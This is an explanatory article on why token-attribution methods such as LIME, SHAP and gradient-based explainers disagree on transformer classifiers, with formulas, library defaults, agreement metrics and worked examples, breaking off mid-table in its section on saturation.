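# Why LIME, SHAP and gradient methods give different token attributions for the same transformer

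## Token attributions and the two families of explainer

A token attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each word or word piece of an input text contributed to one output of a model. People use these scores to check what a trained model relied on, for instance whether a classifier of medical abstracts reacted to the name of a disease or to incidental phrasing. An explainer is a method that produces these scores for a trained model. Commonly used explainers often give different scores for the same model, text and prediction.

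A short sentence is enough to see it. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, the paper that introduced a software library of that name, ran six explainers on "Great movie for a great nap!". The classifier was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, fine-tuned to sort text into negative, neutral and positive. It missed the joke and gave "positive" a probability of 0.92. (The paper's running text describes the error the other way round, but the printed output is clear.) Three of the six explainers gave these scores for the positive class:

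| Token | Partition SHAP | LIME | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| nap | −0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP for text, ranks the two "greats" highest and "nap" lowest. The plain gradient ranks "nap" highest. LIME gives the second "great" its largest score in absolute size, but the score is negative, as if the word had counted against the positive verdict. Each method alone would suggest a different explanation of the verdict.

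### What a transformer classifier computes

A transformer works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) gives an example in which "unloading" enters the model as "un" and "loading". Each token then becomes an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) mathematically analyses a small transformer that uses 128 numbers per token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

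Attention is the step that mixes information between tokens. For each token $t$ the network computes a value vector $v_t$ and a weight $\alpha_t$, and then forms the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. The weights are positive and add up to one. Each depends on how well a "query" vector $q$ matches the token's "key" vector $k_t$:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

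where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In many classifiers the query that counts at the end belongs to a special token at the start of the text, which gathers up the rest of the sentence for the final decision. The model of Lopardo and colleagues does this once, in several parallel copies called heads. Working transformers stack many such layers with further processing in between, and the numbers that training has to set run into the hundreds of millions.

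A last layer turns the result into one number per class, the logit $\ell_c$, and a function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Only differences between logits matter here. In the "nap" example, the probabilities were 0.92 for positive, 0.06 for neutral and 0.01 for negative, so the positive logit exceeded the neutral one by about 2.7 and the negative one by about 4.2. A token can therefore raise the probability of "positive" by lowering another class's logit, even if the positive logit stays the same. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes another library of explainers, which explains logits by default because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on every class's logit.

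So "the output" can mean two different quantities, and comparisons of explainers do not always use the same one for every method. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) define occlusion scores (the change when one token is removed) on a probability and Input×Gradient scores on a logit.

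A derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount. If the derivative of the positive logit with respect to one entry of the embedding of "nap" is 0.5, then raising that entry by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. Such small changes are possible for embeddings but not for tokens, which are discrete, so *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes gradient methods as estimates of sensitivity with respect to embeddings.

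A token with 128 embedding entries has 128 derivatives, which together form its gradient, but an attribution is a single score. One way to get that score is to take the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative. Another method, called Input×Gradient, multiplies each derivative by the matching embedding entry and adds up the products, so the score can be positive or negative.

Lopardo and colleagues applied seven ways of scoring tokens to one prediction of a sentiment classifier. All seven marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and Input×Gradient showed that its contribution was negative. The other five did not show the direction of its effect.

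### What an attribution claims

Token attributions support a narrower claim than the coloured words on a screen suggest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, treats attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its input features. The survey distinguishes this from explanation in general, which also includes examples and counterfactuals, and from causal effect. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and interpreting them causally requires assumptions about how the data arose that authors rarely state.

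A score of 0.35 for "great" therefore applies only to one model and one sentence. It is not evidence that reviews containing "great" tend to be positive, and replacing the word with "long" would not necessarily lower the probability by 0.35. The score's meaning depends on choices inside the explainer, such as what stands in for a missing token and which altered inputs the method examines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions. If they are right, the question of which tokens mattered is incomplete unless it specifies a comparison.

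### Outputs only, or the model's internals

The explainers fall into two families according to what they need from the model.

Perturbation-based explainers change the text, run the model again and record how the output changes. Occlusion, LIME and the SHAP variants for text work this way. They need only the model's outputs, so they can be used on a model that is available only through an API that returns probabilities. Gradient-based explainers (plain gradient, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients) need derivatives, which require access to the model itself, including its weights. *Learning to Explain* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing LIME as treating the classifier as a black box and Integrated Gradients as using its internals.

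The two families also differ in how much computation they need. Poché and colleagues estimate that a typical attribution takes 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations. Long texts can need far more runs. To keep the scores stable, Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each medical abstract for LIME and 1,000 for SHAP. Both families also work on models that generate text, where each generated token counts as a separate prediction with its own attribution.

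The two families are closely related because, as Poché and colleagues point out, a gradient measures the effect of a perturbation as its size shrinks towards zero. But one family removes whole tokens and the other makes tiny changes to embeddings, and a model can respond very differently to the two. Deleting "nap" may leave the output unchanged even if a tiny shift in its embedding changes the output a lot. A SHAP score near zero and a large gradient would then both be correct. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes a similar, more general argument that the disagreement comes mainly from how the methods measure effects, and much less from some explanations being better than others. The difference between the families cannot explain every disagreement, though, since LIME and Partition SHAP both remove tokens and still gave "great"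 opposite signs.

Attention weights fit neither family, although the model already computes them and they come one per token. They are always positive, so they cannot show that a word counted against the prediction, and they ignore everything the network does afterwards. In the extreme case described by Lopardo and colleagues, the last layer maps a token's value vector to zero, and the token has no influence however large its weight. In their "questionable" example, the attention scores ranked "popular" first, while all the other methods disagreed. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) makes an exception for the classification token's weights, but holds that the rest do not necessarily indicate the final output. Some comparisons also include hybrids that multiply attention weights by gradients.

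Plain gradients and occlusion were already in use for images by 2014. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME in 2016. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published Integrated Gradients. In 2019, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores, found poor correlation, and treated this as evidence against attention as an explanation. Their argument assumes that a good explanation should match other explanations. Neely, Schouten and colleagues examined this assumption under the name "agreement as evaluation" in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) and came to doubt it. Krishna, Han and colleagues gave disagreement between explanation methods its lasting name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered the problem at work.

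### Measuring agreement

Raw scores from two explainers are not comparable. LIME's scores are coefficients of a fitted linear model, while SHAP's are shares of a difference in output. Of the 25 people Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said they do not compare the values. They look instead at which features rank highest, in what order, and with what sign, and the usual measures of agreement are based on these same criteria.

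Top-k agreement takes the $k$ highest-scored tokens from each explainer, normally by absolute size, and counts how many the two sets share. Dividing the count $m$ by $k$ gives what Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement. Dividing it by the number of tokens in either set gives the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{m}{2k-m}$$

The Jaccard index is the stricter of the two measures, and people tend to misread it. With 20 tokens per set, a value of 0.33 means that the sets share 10 tokens, since $10/30 = 0.33$. That is half of each set, which sounds much better than 0.33. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues report 0.33 for one cancer abstract and 0.27, or 8 to 9 shared tokens, for their whole comparison.

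Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the level expected by chance. If a text has 200 distinct tokens and two people each pick 20 at random, each token on one list has a one in ten chance of being on the other, so the lists will share about 2. That gives a Jaccard index of about 0.05, so 0.27 would be far above chance. In a text of 60 distinct tokens, the same random picks would share between 6 and 7, for an index of about 0.20.

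Short texts can mislead in the other direction too. Kamp and colleagues show a 13-token example in which no two of their methods select the same top four, and 12 of the 13 tokens make somebody's top four. It looks like chaos, and coverage that wide is about what pure chance gives: six random picks of four would cover between 11 and 12 tokens on average. (They go on to argue that the picks are not random, because they cluster in the same phrases.)

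The choice of $k$ also affects the measured agreement. In the "nap" table, the top two tokens of Partition SHAP and of the plain gradient don't overlap, but their top threes share "great" and "movie", so raising $k$ from 2 to 3 raises the Jaccard index from 0 to 0.5.

Sign agreement counts a shared token only if both explainers give it the same sign. In the table, Partition SHAP and LIME share two of their top three tokens, again "great" and "movie", but disagree on the sign of both, so their feature agreement is two thirds and their sign agreement is zero. Sign agreement provides little information when one explainer's scores are never negative.

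Rank correlation uses the whole list of tokens. Kendall's tau is calculated from the share $p$ of token pairs that both explainers put in the same order. If there are no ties, $\tau = 2p - 1$. A tau of 1 means identical order, 0 means agreement on half the pairs, which is the chance level, and 0.4 means agreement on 70 percent. Krishna and colleagues report $p$ as "pairwise rank agreement" and use Spearman's coefficient for rank correlation.

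Tau also depends on whether the tokens are ranked by absolute size or by signed score, as the table shows. For the same model and explainers, LIME and the plain gradient agree on 18 of 21 pairs when the seven tokens are ranked by absolute size, which gives a tau of 0.71. Ranking by signed score reduces the agreement to 9 pairs and tau to −0.14. A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which ranking was used.

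### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether explainers agree is a separate question from whether any of them is right, and "right" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Attanasio and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's inner workings, and plausibility as how well it matches human reasoning.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers ask people to mark the words that justify a label and compare those words with the top-scored tokens. In the dataset that Kamp and colleagues used, three annotators did this for every item. Faithfulness is harder to measure because researchers don't know the true contribution of each token inside a transformer. Agreement between two explainers does not establish that contribution, as both may share an assumption that is wrong for the model.

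"Great movie for a great nap!" shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. A person asked which word reveals the reviewer's opinion would pick "nap". Of the three columns in the table, only the plain gradient's ranks that word first, so it looks the most plausible. Yet the classifier called the sentence positive with 92 percent probability, so it can hardly have used "nap" the way a person does. Attanasio and colleagues interpret this as the word "great" pushing the prediction towards positive whatever the context. If they are right, the attribution that ranks "great" first and gives "nap" nothing is the more faithful one, and it looks wrong to a human reader because the model made a mistake.

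## How LIME and SHAP score tokens by removing them

Occlusion is the simplest perturbation-based explainer. It removes one token, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Write $N$ for the set of all tokens in a text and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The occlusion score of token $i$ is then

$$o_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A text of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ runs of the model, one for the full text and one per removal. ("Removing" can mean cutting the token out or putting a placeholder where it stood, and the choice affects the scores of every perturbation-based explainer.)

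Occlusion removes only one token at a time, so it misses effects that appear only when two tokens are removed together. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains at least one word of praise, and a review contains two. Removing either word alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero, even though the output depends only on those two words. LIME and SHAP avoid this problem by removing several tokens at a time.

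### LIME: a linear model of damaged copies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. To explain a prediction about a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with words removed, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out mathematically what the standard software does at each step.

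LIME first counts the number $d$ of distinct words in the text. For each copy of the text, it draws a number $s$ uniformly from 1 to $d$ and removes $s$ of those words at random. The copy's mask $z$ has a one for each word kept and a zero for each word removed.

With this two-stage draw, LIME removes one word as often as it removes ten, even though a 20-word text has only 20 ways to remove one word and 184,756 ways to remove ten. Any particular single-word removal therefore comes up about 9,200 times as often as any particular ten-word removal. If all masks were equally likely, single-word removals would make up 0.002 percent of the sample.

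LIME then runs the classifier on every copy and notes the probability of the class in question. Each copy also gets a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the full text. The distance is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a mask of all ones, which works out as $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$, and a function called the kernel turns the distance into a weight:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

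$\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default of 0.25, a copy of a 20-word text has a weight of 0.99 if it lacks one word, 0.50 if it lacks ten, and 0.008 if it lacks 19. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on how many words are missing. Removing "nap" and removing "a" put a copy at the same distance from the original, regardless of how each removal affects the meaning.

The last step is a weighted linear regression over the $n$ copies. LIME looks for the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ that minimise

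$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \beta^\top z_i \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's output on copy $i$. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of word $j$. The term with $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero, and Mardaoui and Garreau drop it from their analysis because it hardly matters with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words. The original paper differs in small ways. Its kernel has no 2 in the denominator, so the same width means a different neighbourhood, and it first selects a fixed number of words with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.

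### The library's defaults

The LIME documentation lists 5,000 copies, cosine distance, ridge regression (the $\lambda$ term above) and a kernel width of 25 as the defaults for text. This width is equivalent to $\nu = 0.25$ because the code multiplies the distance by 100.

Other defaults matter more to someone comparing explainers. The library returns ten words by default, so a top-20 comparison needs a different setting. It also explains the class with index 1, which is the second class because numbering starts at zero. If a classifier lists its classes as negative, neutral and positive, the default explains "neutral".

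The library also splits text into words at spaces and punctuation. LIME therefore gives a word one score even where the tokenizer splits it into several tokens, so comparing LIME with a token-level explainer requires choosing how to match their scores. By default, LIME also removes every occurrence of a word at once. If "good" appears ten times, a mask either keeps all ten or drops all ten, and the word gets a single score for the whole text. The documentation recommends switching this default off only for classifiers that use word order, which include transformers.

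Mardaoui and Garreau worry most about the kernel width. They know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their experiments the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

### When a linear model is enough

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME behaves sensibly on simple models. If the classifier is linear in its word features, a word's LIME score is approximately the classifier's coefficient for the word times the word's value in the document. For small decision trees, the words that determine the prediction get large scores. These results are reassuring, but they cover models that hardly need an explainer. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

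LIME reports how well its linear model fits as an $R^2$ value. A poor fit is a useful warning, but a good fit is weaker evidence. According to the documentation of ELI5, another library with a version of LIME, a high score may only mean that the altered texts were too easy and uniform, or that the weights made the neighbourhood too small to be interesting.

### SHAP: averaging over orders

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The tokens are the players and the model's output is the payout. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for shapiq, a library of such methods, applies this setup to a transformer trained on film reviews.

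Start from an empty text and add the tokens one at a time, in any order, until the text is complete. Each arrival moves the output up or down, and the token that has just arrived gets the credit. The trouble is that a token's credit depends on what was there already. The word "not" may do little on its own and a great deal once "good" is present. The Shapley value removes the dependence on any one order by averaging the credit over all $n!$ of them:

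$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when token $i$ is added to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of token orderings in which exactly the tokens of $S$ come before $i$.

Within any single order, the changes add up to the difference between the output on the full text and the output on the empty one. The averages must then add up to it as well:

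$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

This additivity lets a user read SHAP scores as shares of the output, but only if the scores are on the right scale. In the "nap" table, the Partition SHAP scores add up to 0.98, more than the whole probability of 0.92, so they are probably rescaled or refer to some other quantity.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued for Shapley values by showing that only they have three properties, among explanations that assign one number per feature and add the numbers up. Local accuracy means that the base value $v(\varnothing)$ and the scores add up to the model's output. Missingness means that anything absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before, whatever other tokens are present, its score must not go down.

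The theorem assumes that a way of removing features has already been chosen. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the features in $S$, but text users normally get something different, because the SHAP library's documentation describes a text masker that hides tokens instead. The theorem also matters only to someone who wants those three properties. Occlusion already gives the exact answer to a user who wants to know what would happen if a single word were missing, although its scores don't add up to any particular total.

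### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

The Shapley formula looks nothing like LIME's regression, but Lundberg and Lee found that a regression can produce the same numbers. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to masks by weighted least squares, as LIME does, with no penalty term and with this weight for a mask that keeps $k$ of $n$ tokens:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

When $k = 0$ or $k = n$, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so in practice the linear model must exactly reproduce the transformer's outputs on the empty and the full text. This is the additivity property again. Among the remaining masks, those that keep almost all or almost none of the tokens have the largest weights.

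Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's kernel and penalty as heuristic choices and conclude that LIME must therefore violate local accuracy, consistency or both. In the four-token example below, LIME violates both.

### Partition SHAP, the default for text

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output on all $2^n$ masks, which means 1,048,576 runs for 20 tokens. KernelSHAP can estimate the values from a sample of the masks, though sampling makes the estimates noisy. Lundberg and Lee report that it reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs than sampling token orders.

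Partition SHAP needs fewer model runs because it groups neighbouring tokens. It arranges the text as a tree, joining tokens into small chunks and those into larger ones until one chunk covers the whole text. It then divides the credit from the top down, first between the two largest chunks, then between the two parts of each, and so on to single tokens. While it divides one chunk, it keeps or removes each chunk that branched off higher up the tree as a whole, which rules out most masks. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players that come in groups.

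According to the SHAP documentation, the number of runs needed for the exact calculation grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced. A balanced binary tree with $n$ tokens requires $2(n^2-1)/3 + 2$ different masks. A text of 64 tokens therefore takes 2,732 runs, while exact Shapley values would take about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

Most people who run SHAP on text use this variant, Partition SHAP. The SHAP library's main interface chooses an algorithm automatically unless the user specifies one, and the tutorial notebook *Partition explainer* gives Partition SHAP as the default for text and images. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, an example with a summarisation model, also uses the partition explainer. ferret, the library used for the "nap" table, selects it explicitly in its source code.

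The notebook also explains that when the number of runs is limited, Partition SHAP often stops before it reaches single tokens and leaves the credit on a chunk. The notebook describes this as reasonable for text, since a phrase can earn credit as a whole. In a ranking of tokens, however, the order within such a chunk may mean very little.

### The cost in model calls

Occlusion needs 65 model runs for a text of 64 tokens, while LIME needs 5,000 by default, whatever the text's length. How long these runs take depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, but they needed around ten minutes for each prediction of an image network.

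For large language models, the number of model calls grows with the length of the answer as well as the prompt. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an article in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, estimates that Shapley values take a couple of hundred calls or more for each output token, so an answer of six tokens needs over a thousand. Treating several tokens as one unit, such as the words of a place name or a whole paragraph, reduces the number of calls. Some commercial models return no probabilities, and for these the article suggests recording only whether the most likely token changes, which makes the scores much rougher.

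### Four tokens worked through

An example invented for this report makes the differences visible. A text has four tokens, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the model's output is

$$f = 0.5a + bcd$$

where each letter is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is not. Token $a$ adds half a point in any company. Tokens $b$, $c$ and $d$ add a full point, but only if all three are there, like the words of "over the moon". The output is 1.5 on the full text and 0 on the empty one.

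With occlusion, removing $a$ lowers the output from 1.5 to 1, so $a$ scores 0.5. Removing $b$ makes the product zero and lowers the output to 0.5, so $b$ scores 1, as do $c$ and $d$. The scores add up to 3.5, more than twice the output they are meant to explain, because $b$, $c$ and $d$ each get full credit for the 1 that their product contributes.

For SHAP, $a$ adds 0.5 in every order, so its score is 0.5. Token $b$ adds 1 when it comes after both $c$ and $d$, and nothing otherwise. Since $b$, $c$ and $d$ are equally likely to come last among the three, each scores $1/3$. The formula gives the same score for $b$, which adds 1 to only two sets. These are $\{c,d\}$, with a weight of $2!\,1!/4! = 1/12$, and $\{a,c,d\}$, with a weight of $3!\,0!/4! = 1/4$, and the weights add up to $1/3$. The total is now $0.5 + 3 \times 1/3 = 1.5$, as it should be.

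LIME's scores depend on how the masks are weighted. Suppose first that all 16 masks count equally. The regression coefficient of $b$ is the average output over the eight masks with $b$ minus the average over the eight without it. The product $bcd$ equals 1 in two of the eight masks with $b$ (one with $a$, one without) and in none of the masks without $b$, so $b$ scores $2/8 = 1/4$. Token $a$ scores 0.5. The linear model has an intercept of $-0.25$ and predicts 1.0 for the full text, where the true output is 1.5, so it violates local accuracy.

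If the kernel is so narrow that only the full text and the four single removals count, the linear model has five data points and five unknowns, the intercept and four coefficients. It therefore fits the points exactly, and its coefficients are the occlusion scores, which are 0.5 for $a$ and 1 for each of the others.

The library does neither of these things. With the sampling scheme that Mardaoui and Garreau describe and the default width of 0.25, the coefficients are about 0.28 for $a$ and 0.30 for $b$, $c$ and $d$, close enough that sampling noise can change their order. The score for $a$ is low, even though $a$ contributes exactly 0.5 in every possible mask, because LIME removes at least one word from every random copy. The regression also includes the original text, but only as one row in 5,000. In nearly all the data, the product $bcd$ therefore equals 1 only when the missing word is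 $a$, and the regression attributes part of the product's effect to the absence of $a$. If the model were $0.5a$ alone, $a$ would score 0.5. Adding $bcd$ lowers that score without changing what $a$ contributes, which violates consistency.

(The effect fades in longer texts. If the four tokens stand among a great many words that have no influence, the default scores approach 0.5 for $a$ and about 0.43 for the others.)

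Partition SHAP needs a tree that groups the tokens. If the tree pairs $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$, each pair gets half of the point from $bcd$. Token $b$ gets all of its pair's half because $a$ is not in the product, while $c$ and $d$ split their half equally.

| Token | Occlusion | LIME, single removals only | LIME, equal weights | LIME, default settings | SHAP | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
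| $a$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $b$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| $c$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| $d$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Although the model is a one-line formula, explainers from the same family give different top tokens. Token $a$ comes first under SHAP and last under occlusion. Partition SHAP also gives $b$ a different score from $c$ and $d$, although the formula treats all three alike. More model runs would not remove this difference, because 0.50 and 0.25 are the exact Owen values for this tree.

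### Same linear model, different weights

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP all fit a linear model to masks by least squares, but differ in which masks they use and how heavily they weight each one. Their broader framework also covers gradient methods. Sarpong and Commey classify the methods differently, defining SHAP by what it means for a feature to be absent and LIME by which altered inputs it treats as local. This classification is reasonable, but it can hide how closely related the two methods are.

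The table applies the formulas above to a text of 20 words. It shows the total weight each method places on all masks with a given number of removals, scaled so that single removals have a weight of 1.

| Words removed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, default settings | 1 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1 |

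LIME gives a text steadily less weight as more words are removed. KernelSHAP's weight falls and then rises again, so a text with only one word left counts as much as a text with one word missing. A transformer may well respond to a lone word in ways that have little to do with how it handles the same word in a sentence. It is debatable whether those responses belong in an explanation of the sentence, but SHAP includes them because its definition covers every order in which tokens can be added, and each order begins with a single token.

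The weights matter only because the tokens interact. For $0.5a$ alone, every method returns 0.5. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each, and Shapley values have the same property, so all the disagreement in the example comes from $bcd$. There, $b$ adds 1 when $c$ and $d are both present and 0 otherwise, and a linear model can only give $b$ an average of the two. Occlusion uses the value at the full text, which is 1. SHAP averages over the orders in which tokens can be added, and $c$ and $d$ both come before $b$ in a third of them. LIME with equal weights averages over masks, and a quarter of those contain both $c$ and $d$.

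The pattern reverses for redundant words. Suppose a text contains two words of praise and the output is 1 if at least one is present. Occlusion gives each word 0. SHAP gives each $1/2$, because only the first word added changes the output, and each word comes first in half of the orderings. LIME at its default settings gives each about 0.37 if the text is long and nothing else in it matters. For the three-word phrase in a long text, LIME gave each word 0.43 and SHAP gave 0.33. Compared with SHAP, LIME's default neighbourhood therefore gives more weight to words that work only in combination and less to redundant ones.

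In "Great movie for a great nap!", LIME scored both uses of "great" below zero, while Partition SHAP ranked them highest. If the classifier needed only one "great" to call the sentence positive, LIME's scores should be lower than SHAP's, but not negative. LIME's score of −0.24 for the second "great" means that, in its weighted sample, copies with that word tended to get a lower probability of "positive" than comparable copies without it. Perhaps the classifier responds that way to some of the sentences with words removed, or perhaps the two explainers replace the removed words with different things.

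## How gradient methods score tokens

Gradient methods compute derivatives with a backward pass through the network, which is also used in training. One pass gives the derivatives for every token, so the simplest gradient methods need only one pass, however long the text is.

### Plain gradient and Input×Gradient

Write $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $f$ for the output. The plain gradient method computes the vector

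$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

and usually scores the token by its length $\lVert g_i \rVert$.

The length measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution even in a linear model. Take $f = 2x + y$ with $x = 0.1$ and $y = 5$. The gradient is 2 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, so $x$ ranks first, although it supplies only 0.2 of the output of 5.2. People who debug linear models avoid this by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as a deep network's counterpart to the coefficients, which leads to Input×Gradient:

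$$s_i = e_i^\top g_i$$

This score estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. The estimate is exact for a linear model, where the slope is constant, but for a transformer it is an extrapolation from the slope at one point.

### SmoothGrad

The slope at one point can be a poor guide even to the immediate surroundings. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, blame the noisy scores of Input×Gradient in deep models on "gradient shattering", in which the gradient varies erratically between nearby inputs. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on image classifiers, proposed averaging the plain gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

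$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(e + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

For text, SmoothGrad adds noise to the embeddings and averages the resulting gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that averaging cancels random fluctuations and keeps the main signal, but describes the model's local behavior slightly less precisely. The noise level $\sigma$ determines how far from the input the method samples, and Han and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad converges to the plain gradient as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

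The argument for smoothing was based largely on how the maps looked. *SmoothGrad* reports that smoothing improved their "visual coherence", which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Visual coherence also doesn't apply to a list of token scores.

### Saturation

All three methods examine the model at the input or close to it, so they can miss a token if the output is flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan show the problem with a function of one variable:

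$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The output rises in step with $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from then on. Let the baseline be $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and only $x$ can be responsible, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Input×Gradient multiplies that zero by 2 and gets zero as well.

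A word that influenced the output can get a gradient near zero if the output has stopped responding to small changes in that word, a problem called saturation. For example, when a review contains more praise than the classifier needs, slightly weakening one word of praise may not change the output, even though praise decided the verdict. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as disqualifying. Their "sensitivity" axiom requires a non-zero score for a feature whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

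### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients repairs the problem by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The attribution path is a straight line from the baseline embeddings $e'$ to the real ones $e$. The method averages the gradient along this line and multiplies it by the difference between the two ends:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e_i')^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\bigl(e' + \alpha(e - e')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

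In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The input differs by 2 between the ends of the line, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in output.

That match is guaranteed. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at a rate of $\sum_i (e_i - e_i')^\top \partial f/\partial e_i$, and adding up a rate of change from start to finish gives the total change. Hence

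$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(e) - f(e')$$

This property is called completeness. SHAP also has it, described earlier as additivity. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad do not, because the lengths of gradient vectors need not add up to the output. Input×Gradient has it only for certain kinds of network, which do not include transformers.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points, so completeness holds only approximately. In the example, five equally spaced points give 0.8 and 51 points give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the true change in output, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly non-linear. They advise users to compare the sum with the change in output and add steps if the two differ. The plain gradient can't be checked this way because it has no total to compare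 against.

Adding a second input shows how saturation affects a ranking. Let $f(x, y) = \min(x, 1) + 0.1y$, where the first term is the function above, and take $x = 2$, $y = 1$ and a baseline of zero for both. The output rises by 1.1 from the baseline, and $x$ accounts for 1 of that.

| Method | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.10 |
| Input×Gradient | 0 | 0.10 |
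| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.02 | 0.10 |
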